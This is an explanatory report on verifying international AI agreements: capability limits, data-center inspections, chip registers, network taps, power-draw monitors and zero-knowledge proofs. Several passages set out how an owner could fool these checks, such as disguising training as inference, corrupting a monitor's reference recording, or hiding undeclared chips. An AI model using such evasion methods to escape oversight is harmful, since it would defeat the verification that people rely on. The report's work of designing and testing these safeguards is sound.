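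President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed in September on safety standards that include independent audits. The standards are voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), so they set no binding limit to verify. The audits could still give outsiders some practice at examining these companies.

### Limits on capability

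OpenAI has proposed common limits on capability rather than computing. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity is calculated from pretraining loss. The tester shows the model text it has not seen before and records the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

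OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

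On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea to limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. The proposal barely mentions tools for checking on rivals, and the Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either essay.

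A perplexity limit would go out of date more slowly than a FLOP threshold, because perplexity reflects much of the improvement from better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

In a reply on December 4, Kaplan praised loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. According to figures in the same reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that capping pretraining alone would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

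Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap by comparing reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly since a cap would push developers to look for improvements elsewhere.

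Two companies' scores are also hard to compare. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 760 on the same passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but each lab also tests its models on its own private code. A common test would require all labs to use the same text. Developers could train on that text if they obtained it, so an independent party would have to keep it secret and run the test.

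With a compute cap, a verifier can add up operations without asking how clever the resulting model is. A capability limit would require it to check several further things:

- The developer submitted its most capable model, and not an older or deliberately weakened version.
- The test material was absent from the training data.
- The result reflects reinforcement learning and any tools that the model can use, as well as pretraining.
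- The developer has not made the model substantially better since the test, which may take little computing.
- The safeguards required for passing the limit exist and work.

The final item requires a judgment about safety research, which counting chips can't provide. The others require access to the model, which a government might regard as a national secret. Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the labs. These evaluators could test only the models they knew about, so a verifier would still have to look for undeclared clusters. A capability limit between rival states would therefore probably need more verification than a compute cap.

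IFP, a think tank, has proposed a rule triggered by a different measurement. Experts would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, for instance into inference and new applications. The rule would take effect only when somebody could show that a company had crossed a threshold, so it first requires a tool that reliably measures how much research AI is doing inside a company.

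### What each plan needs before its first limit

The last column of the table follows from each plan's sequence.

| Plan | First limit | Tools required beforehand | Stated duration | If the tools are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on AI in data centers; no particular cap | Existing hardware for some agreements; new hardware and a shared data center for others | "Within a few years", given serious effort | States can begin only with agreements that existing hardware can check |
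| Plan A, AI Futures Project | US–China deal in 2029 | Crude checks for a stopgap deal | One to two years to prepare monitoring technology, according to Astral Codex Ten | The stopgap lasts longer |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP | Chip tracking and physical access for inspectors | No wait for new tools; the treaty could last decades | The cap stays; owners face more inspections and may lose permitted uses |
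| Shih and colleagues | – | – | – | Talks and joint research continue |
| Guterres's call, Xinhua | A risk framework, with no specific cap | – | One year to develop the framework | The framework could still go ahead, with weaker oversight |
| OpenAI, Pachocki | Common limits based on perplexity and other measurements | Comparable scores across labs | – | Without comparable scores, no common limit; without better monitoring of AI, the limit stays in place |
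| IFP | Incentives to redirect resources once automated AI research passes a threshold | A measure of automated AI research | – | Nobody can show that the rule applies |

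## How quickly declarations and data-center inspections could begin

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give its parties 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and hand over a register of what is there. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) This needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could be checking chip counts against unique identifiers in less than a year, and jointly monitoring what goes in and out of data centers in less than two. Most of the time would go on negotiation, recruitment and paperwork, so past arms control treaties are a better guide to the schedule than laboratory research.

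### From a definition to a permanent presence

The parties first have to agree on what counts as a site. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, treats buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, share a hardware owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 km. A treaty needs a stricter definition, because an owner who can choose site boundaries could split a large cluster into several small ones. The MIRI draft counts connected chips instead of buildings and forbids parties to break up clusters or rotate chips between sites to stay under its threshold of 16 H100s. But 16 H100s fit in two servers, so this definition would cover far more places than anyone has listed.

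Owners would then report the location, type and quantity of their chips to the MIRI register, along with serial numbers where available and the links between the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off working chips and keep them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it rises by about a third in 90 days, the longest gap allowed between updates.

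The verifier compares the register with records that the owner doesn't control, such as chip makers' sales records and cloud companies' billing records. Ansari rates the billing records as usable now, but each cloud company's records cover only its own customers, and they omit chips that a firm runs on its own premises.

Satellite images can reveal large buildings but are poor for counting the chips inside, so someone has to count them on site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment, compare the result with permits for backup generators, and then calculate the number of chips. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 H100s. A server with eight of them draws about 10.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, so the chips should need about 145 megawatts. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor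 of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which for an estimate of 145 megawatts means a range of about 71,000 to 140,000 chips. An owner with another 30,000 undeclared H100s in the building could easily pass this check, and those chips could finish the example run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

Before that, the parties have to agree on access: how much notice inspectors give, how many may come, how long they may stay and which areas they may enter. They also have to train inspectors. Data-center engineers are the natural recruits, but many of them work for the companies they would be inspecting. Teams then carry out baseline inspections, visiting every declared site to confirm or correct the register. Continuous monitoring follows, with cameras, seals, repeat visits and perhaps inspectors stationed permanently at the gate.

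Much of this can happen at the same time. Governments can recruit and train inspectors before there is a treaty, and they can collect satellite images and public permits without anyone's consent. Owners can prepare inventories while diplomats argue about access. But owners can't finish the register until the parties have settled the definition, and inspectors need both the register and a right to enter before they can do a baseline inspection. Continuous monitoring has to come last, because searching every truck can show only that a building's contents haven't changed, which is of little use if nobody knows what they were.

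### How long earlier regimes took

Stand-up time is the time from a decision to create a verification regime to its first reliable findings. The fastest relevant precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty required baseline inspections between 30 and 90 days after it took effect. Both countries began these inspections on July 1, 1988, and finished by August 29, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

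Those 90 days followed months of preparation. A Pentagon task force was already planning the inspections before the two leaders signed the treaty on December 8, 1987. In January, President Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency (*A New Treaty, A New Agency*). On February 8, 40 military personnel and two civilians reported to a vacant office in Washington (*Critical Months, Intense Preparations*). By mid-March they had identified 200 inspectors, most of whom took a training course, and mock inspections followed in the spring. *Setting Up An Agency* describes 60-to-70-hour weeks and a serious shortage of support staff. When the treaty took effect on June 1, the two sides exchanged updated lists of their missiles, with the coordinates and a diagram of each site. The last baseline inspection took place almost nine months after the signing.

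The agency had advantages that an AI inspectorate would lack. It could borrow officers, Russian linguists and transport aircraft from the armed forces, and the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years. Most of the sites were also military bases, which the hosts could order to admit inspectors. Most large AI data centers belong to companies, so governments may need new laws to send foreign inspectors into them. The US law that made American firms comply with the chemical weapons treaty dates from 1998, the year after the treaty took effect.

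That treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a much slower precedent. It opened for signature on January 13, 1993, and took effect on April 29, 1997, according to SIPRI (1997), a peace research institute in Stockholm. A Preparatory Commission did the groundwork in between. At their first conference, the members approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already made, the Arms Control Association reported.

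Despite four years of preparation, only 31 of the 87 states that owed a first declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention submitted it within the 30-day deadline. By the end of the year, 73 of 105 had submitted one, and many of the declarations were incomplete. These figures come from the *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) by the OPCW, the body that carries out the convention. Its inspectors still completed 125 inspections in 22 countries that year and found errors in what states had declared.

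Iran and six powers agreed on the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, and it took effect in 2016 with extensive IAEA monitoring, according to Wasil and colleagues. But the agency had existed since 1957 and had been inspecting Iranian sites since an opposition group exposed the secret program in 2002. It had to expand existing work, whereas AI inspectors would have to start from nothing.

| Regime | Deadline | Preparation before it took effect | Result |
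|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Baseline inspections 30 to 90 days after taking effect | Almost six months from signature | Baseline finished within the deadline |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | First declarations within 30 days | More than four years | 36% on time; 70% after eight months |
| Iran nuclear deal | – | An existing agency with experience in the country | In effect the year after agreement |

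A deal between the United States and China alone could probably follow something like the INF schedule, with extra time for legislation and for finding people who know both data centers and the other country's language. Twelve to 18 months from the decision to a finished baseline seems reasonable, or less if training starts during the talks. A treaty open to every country would probably take several years and would have to begin with some declarations missing. MIRI's 120 days could be enough to register the largest sites if owners had their inventories ready. Moving all the smaller clusters into declared facilities in that time looks much harder, since somebody must find or build the space and the treaty's technical body must approve each transfer.

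### How many inspectors it would take

In December 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centers, with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The number of inspectors needed to visit them regularly is:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × days per visit × team size ÷ days each inspector can travel per year

The length of a visit depends on how thoroughly the team counts. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, so a site with 100,000 chips in these racks has about 1,400 racks. If two people need ten minutes to check a rack against the register, a team of ten can check 240 racks in an eight-hour day and the whole site in six days. A random sample is much quicker. If 1% of the racks don't match the register, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300), and the team can check that many in a day and a quarter. Sampling works only for racks on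 the register, so the team also needs time to walk through the rest of the building.

A visit with four days on site and three for travel and reports takes a week. With teams of ten, as under the INF Treaty, and quarterly visits to match MIRI's register updates, 99 sites need 99 × 4 × 7 × 10 = 27,720 inspector-days a year, more than three times the 7,565 that the OPCW recorded in 1997. If each inspector spends 140 days a year on missions, the regime needs 198 inspectors, about the 200 that the INF Treaty allowed each side. It would also need laboratories, translators and managers.

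The baseline inspections would not need more people than this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, American teams carried out 114 INF baseline inspections in 60 days, or about six for each of the 20 teams the agency had trained. At that pace, 20 teams would inspect 99 data centers in under two months. INF inspectors spent at most 24 hours at a site, but the pace also includes their travel and rest, so it is plausible for four-day visits.

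The number of sites is the least certain figure in the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If the rest sits in data centers of the same average size, there are about 215 sites and the regime needs 430 inspectors. The missing sites are probably smaller, so there would be more of them. Epoch AI's older database of chip clusters has over 500 entries, and visiting 500 sites every quarter would take 1,000 inspectors. Needing that many inspectors is a good reason to make owners consolidate their chips, or to visit small sites less often. The number of known sites also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the list with 13 American sites, and much of the growth since then reflects better research as well as new construction. A compulsory register would presumably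 add many more.

Most of the sites on the list are in the United States, so on current information China's inspectors would have far more to visit than America's. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the opposite imbalance in the INF Treaty, which covered 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. Each visit also requires a team of escorts from the host country.

### What a visit can establish

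Inspectors in a data hall can confirm that the declared chips are present, count them and identify their type. They can also trace the cables to see how many chips could work together on one job, and check whether the machines have power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this with START inspections, in which inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles. Serial numbers are harder to check because each chip sits underneath its cooling hardware. Inspectors would mostly rely on labels and on the numbers that the machine's own software reports, and would take a few servers apart to verify them.

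The INF Treaty is a useful model for AI inspections. Before relying on the declared dimensions of each missile type, one American team and one Soviet team measured randomly chosen examples. Their measurements became the standard for every later inspection. AI inspectors could similarly dismantle one server of each model, record what is inside, and use the results to train the other inspectors.

A visit can't show what the chips computed last month, which is a job for workload attestation.

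A reliable chip count still sets an upper bound on how much computing a site could have done. At the speed assumed for the example cap, a site with fewer than about 7,900 H100s can't perform 10^26 operations in a year. If the site has no fast connection to others, an annual count is nearly enough to rule out a run of that size. An annual count is almost no help at the largest sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the biggest on Epoch AI's list, has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s and could complete the same run in about two days.

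Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labor and leave gaps between visits. Seals can fill some of these gaps. The IAEA's seals carry unique identifiers and show whether anyone has opened them, and inspectors could put similar ones on racks, spare network ports and chips in storage. But an inspector has to return to read them, so a seal may have been broken for three months before anyone discovers it.

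Inspectors could also be stationed at a site permanently. Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors at a time watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, day and night. The same arrangement at 99 data centers would need nearly 3,000 people on duty. Covering only the five largest, where short gaps in monitoring matter most, would need 150. START I also provided for permanent monitoring of some factories, but its successor, New START, dropped it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that expense may have been one reason.

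More equipment would not necessarily speed up verification. A year into the INF inspections, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the United States had sometimes used too much technology, and that complicated monitoring instruments had caused delays. Fewer things could go wrong in the first year of an AI regime that starts with lists, labels and seals.

### Which nuclear inspection tools carry over

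Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs. For each one, Krawec looked for an AI equivalent and considered its technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start. Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but others mainly collect and compare information and carry over to AI more easily.

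Of the three measures Krawec discusses in detail, the most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government, and Epoch AI's list of data centers is already a partial version. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States send the IAEA extra trade data or report more often than they have to, and AI companies could likewise publish more about their computing and outside audits, though this depends on their continued goodwill.

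The third tool, a complete inventory of what a facility holds, is the basis of any declaration regime. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand these inventories. This is a serious obstacle to a global regime but a smaller one to a bilateral deal. Under the INF Treaty, for example, each country's own agency inspected the other's sites without a central inspectorate.

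The IAEA checks what a state reports against what inspectors find and what is publicly known, and this comparison may matter more than any single tool. To go undetected, a data center's false chip register would have to match the chip maker's sales, the power supply and the racks that inspectors happened to sample.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Companies and governments will object that inspectors could also be spies, and there is precedent for their concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* reported that the Pentagon expected its INF inspectors to collect military and industrial intelligence during their visits, and that it gave counterintelligence duties to the escorts of Soviet teams. The United States also rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing its companies' proprietary information.

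Inspectorates deal with this through managed access, which lets the host conceal things unrelated to the treaty as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. INF inspectors traveled with escorts at all times, stayed within the boundaries on an agreed diagram, and could look inside only structures, containers and vehicles big enough to hold a treaty item. The OPCW adopted a confidentiality policy at its members' first conference and set up a commission to settle disputes about leaks. For training runs that need approval, the MIRI draft would require inspectors' access to data to be logged and forbid them to take data or storage devices off the site.

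Counting chips is one of the easier inspections to carry out without exposing confidential information. Inspectors don't need a login, so the host can turn off the screens, cover customers' names and supply the camera. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring which chips a company owns is less sensitive than declaring how it uses them. Owners could therefore submit registers in confidence before the tools to protect information about their training runs are finished.

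Some INF methods work badly for chips, though. A missile stage is several meters long, so the size rule let the Soviet Union keep inspectors out of many smaller spaces, but a prohibited cluster of 17 H100s would fit in a cupboard. A rule based on electricity might work better. For example, inspectors could be allowed into any room with a power supply of more than 20 kilowatts, roughly what 16 H100s need. Inspecting the cabling is also difficult. It would reveal a large cluster's layout, which is valuable to competitors, but if the host covers the cables, inspectors can't tell how many chips can work together.

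Military and intelligence data centers are harder still to inspect. No government is likely to let a rival's engineers walk through one, and if the treaty exempts them, a cheater will put the chips there. Inspectors could instead check the size of the power supply from outside the fence. Colossus 2 runs about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a site limited to 5 megawatts could run about 6,000, too few to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. The power limit would have to shrink as chips became more efficient or negotiators lowered the compute cap, and it would not help with a secret site that draws 500 megawatts.

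## How long it will take to verify what declared chips compute

Counting the chips in a data center gives an upper bound on how much computing the owner could have done, but the largest sites could exceed a training cap within days. To enforce the cap there, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips computed. Engineers have components that can check inference but have mostly tested them on a single chip or rack. Checking training is harder, and David (in Somerville) did not consider the tools ready to deploy in December 2026.

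### A design for existing data centers

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya that MIRI published in June 2026, gives the most detailed design for adding verification to existing data centers. It assumes the hardest case, in which two rival states have the world's best hackers and each works with its own companies. The chip owner may want to hide a prohibited job, and the verifier may want to steal the owner's models and customer data. Cankaya therefore avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

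The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same hash. An owner can therefore commit to the data by handing over its hash, without showing the data to anyone.

For a question to a chatbot, the system would work like this:

1. The question reaches a group of chips over a cable with a network tap on it, and the answer leaves over the same cable. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic without interpreting the contents.
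2. The hashes go to both the verifier and the owner through a glass splitter, which either side can inspect. The owner recalculates them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a record of which job each stretch of traffic belongs to.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the owner to produce the data behind them.
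5. The owner feeds that data into a sealed facility inside the data center. The owner, the verifier and a third party have each supplied a computer there.
6. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and decides whether the rules allow it.
7. The facility releases an answer only if the computers agree. When nothing is wrong, the answer can be as short as the list of hashes that the verifier asked about.

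The owner fails the challenge outright if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the rerun produces a different output, or the computers' results differ from one another, the two sides have to investigate. They would need to agree on the procedure in advance, because a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya points out that cheaters have little to fear if they can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, and that a verifier who treats every bug as a violation will soon wreck the agreement.

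Because the owner keeps records of the traffic, the verifier can recheck them later with better software. A cheater would have to evade future tools as well as current ones.

Cankaya and four co-authors specify the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Besides calculating hashes, their device would rewrite the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message and even out the packets' timing. It would need to process millions of packets a second to handle a single 100-gigabit link, and a large data center would probably need many such devices. The paper sets out a design and reports no measurements from a working device. Cankaya and co-authors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

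A tap of this kind wouldn't directly stop anyone from training a prohibited model inside the building. But it would make the model hard to get out, because the owner would have to explain the traffic. Using the model from outside would also leave unexplained traffic.

### How many records the verifier has to check

A large AI company handles billions of requests a day, so rerunning them all would take about as much computing as the company itself has. Random sampling avoids this. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest record, so the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Cankaya gives these results:

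| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A verifier needs about 3,000 checks to detect a 0.1% rate of false records with 95% confidence, whether the company has a million records or a trillion.

Enforcing the example cap of 10^26 FLOP would take even fewer reruns. At a company with a million H100s, a run at the cap would use about 0.8% of a year's chip time. Suppose the owner disguises the run as permitted work, and the verifier samples records to rerun in proportion to the chip time they account for. About 380 reruns over the year would give a 95% chance of sampling part of the run. If the run were spread evenly over the year, 380 reruns a month would give the same chance of catching it within the first month, and would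 total fewer than 5,000 a year.

The number of reruns is therefore unlikely to delay verification. However, the formula assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If recomputation exposes only half of the false records checked, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. The formula also covers only work that appears in the records, so the verifier needs evidence from the taps or other sensors that the records are complete.

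### Why two honest runs can disagree

Recomputation is simplest when an honest job gives exactly the same result twice. On AI chips it often doesn't, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 at each step, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

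Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the owner has divided the model among chips and how many requests each chip processes together. The resulting differences are tiny, but a language model chooses each token using calculated probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

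Honest owners could therefore fail checks, and the computers in the sealed facility could produce different answers from one another. If the verifier tolerates small differences to avoid these problems, that also leaves some room for hidden information in the answers.

Cankaya proposes logging everything that affects the rounding. Of these factors, only the number of requests in each batch changes during inference, so the owner would have to record one extra number per step. The verifier could then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware. An emulator has done this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Nobody has optimized the emulator for speed, and the slowdown a verifier can accept depends on how many records it samples.

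Owners could instead run software that always adds numbers in the same order. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines both train models with such software, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at 5%. A third option is statistical comparison, which doesn't require an exact match. Amodo's one-rack pilot does this with the DiFR algorithm. Given these options, the rounding problem looks solvable with engineering time and money, at least for inference.

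### Measuring power instead of traffic

A prohibited job whose results never leave the building may not show up on an external tap, but it still uses electricity. A chip's own power readings are of limited use because the owner controls the software that reports them. A verifier could instead clamp its own probe around the power cable.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this at Amodo on an Nvidia H200, a more recent chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and during 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. Software that had learned from some of the models classified recordings of the others as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was easy to recognize mainly because of the moment when the chip updates the model's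 parameters, which doesn't happen during inference.

They also made 680 recordings in which they tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For most of the disguises, a detector trained on the other three caught the training at least 99% of the time. The hardest disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and an extra test designed for it raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. With the same slowdowns, a run at the example cap on 10,000 H100s would take between 13 and 31 months instead of nine and a half. Even an imperfect detector can therefore slow cheating and give inspectors more time.

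At 97% accuracy, a monitor that watches a chip constantly would still misclassify about 500 of the 17,280 five-second windows in a day. A usable monitor has to combine evidence from many windows before it raises an alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows look wrong. The verifier first records the chip doing the work that its owner has declared. The monitor learns from that recording and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of AI training. A cheater would have to imitate the specific declared work, which is harder than not looking like training.

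Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current from an H200 that Amodo hosted. Software that had learned from recordings of inference and idle time flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

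The main weakness is the reference recording. If it leaves out some declared work, the monitor usually raises false alarms, so the verifier would know something was wrong. When idle time was missing, for instance, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. But if the owner trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training, and because it raises no false alarms during declared work, it looks to the verifier like a working monitor.

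Inspectors would therefore have to watch the session in which the references are recorded and make sure that the owner can't train during it. They would need to record on several days, because a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. It also helps to run some known training now and then to check that the monitor flags it. But this training has to resemble the disguised training that the verifier is worried about, because in one of Kimpson's tests a corrupted monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed all of a better-disguised run.

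These results come from one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not tuned to beat the monitor. An AI company serves many models under constantly changing demand, and the verifier would need a reference for every kind of declared work. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Most of the 8.8 hours was idle time, so the rate for busy chips could be much higher.

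A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips raise them together, since a large training run needs that many. This might work well, but it needs testing on a large cluster, where a change in customer demand could also affect thousands of chips at once.

Power readings are more useful when combined with recomputation. Rerunning the declared work shows how much electricity it should have needed, so the verifier can put a much tighter limit on what else the chips could have done. Kimpson cites separate work with Mauricio Baker and E. Graham that found this effect.

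### Proofs that need no trusted computer

For the owner, the sealed facility is the riskiest part of the retrofit design, because the verifier's computers handle the owner's secrets there. Cryptography may make the facility unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The owner would first commit to a model's parameters and could later prove that a particular answer came from that model.

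Such proofs have required too much computation for most uses. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* (February 2026) described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions released FlashProve, a prototype that requires far less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check which model answered them, and adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

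*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Proving an answer took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds.

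An overhead of 72 times would be prohibitive for a company that had to prove every answer, but a verifier needs proofs for only a sample. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove about 9,300 requests of that length in a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of the day's recorded answers were false. Cankaya did the same calculation in June for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves about 108 requests a day on an older chip, and got a limit of 2.7%. The comparison is rough because the models and chips differ, but overhead is no longer a good reason to dismiss proofs for spot checks.

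Reliability matters as much as speed, since a bug in the software could let an owner prove something false. The FlashProve team proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so, as Pogorelec notes, someone still has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

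Rounding is also a problem for zero-knowledge proofs. They work with whole numbers and have to reproduce the rounded arithmetic of AI chips, and in June Cankaya considered it an open problem to do this exactly inside a proof. If the proof and the chip use slightly different arithmetic, the verifier again has to tolerate small mismatches.

A proof that one answer came from an approved model doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. An owner could prove its honest answers while secretly training a model. The verifier still needs taps to commit the owner to a complete record, from which it can choose the answers to be proved. It may also need power probes to look for work that left no traffic. FlashProve could replace the sealed facility for checking inference, but it can't replace the rest of the system and doesn't prove training runs.

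### Why inference checks will probably come first

Ruling out training altogether is easier than measuring permitted training runs, partly because inference traffic is easier to monitor. When chips run only inference, engineers can tap the outside connections of a group of a few hundred chips, because each group can answer questions by itself. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. Cankaya expects the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the very fast connections inside it, probably sampling the traffic because there is too much to record.

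Training is also harder to rerun than inference. Once the verifier's computer has the model, it needs little more data to repeat an answer, because a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes. To repeat one training step for a model with a trillion parameters, the computer also needs the state of the run at that moment, which can take up 10 to 20 terabytes.

Because training sends far more data between racks than inference does, it can also be restricted without inspecting the work at all. Plan A would remove the fast network that connects racks in inference-only data centers. If the remaining connection allowed each rack 10 megabytes a second, which may be enough to serve text, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 28 hours. In ordinary training, racks exchange updates every few seconds. Training methods that communicate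 less would reduce the delay, but there is little public evidence of how well they work across thousands of racks. Video is also a problem because models that generate or process it need far more bandwidth than models that handle text.

Regular memory wipes could reinforce the bandwidth limit by deleting the data a rack had accumulated since the last wipe. In Amodo's first test, a wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped across the rack. Moving the solid-state drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

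Inference-only checks could support a ban or coordinated pause on training, but not a cap, because they can't measure the training runs a cap would permit. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the field's technical and political bets on these checks. Training verification is arguably more demanding but would let some training continue.

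Supporters of the inference-first approach can reply that it is only a first stage, since Plan A would follow it with verified training. One tool that works for a pause is also better than two unfinished ones. Lui doesn't want researchers to abandon inference checks or go straight to training verification, so the disagreement is about how much to rely on one approach. The warning has some force for governments that want a cap, because if all the engineers work on inference, the cap will have to wait or start as a pause, which would require companies to give up much more.

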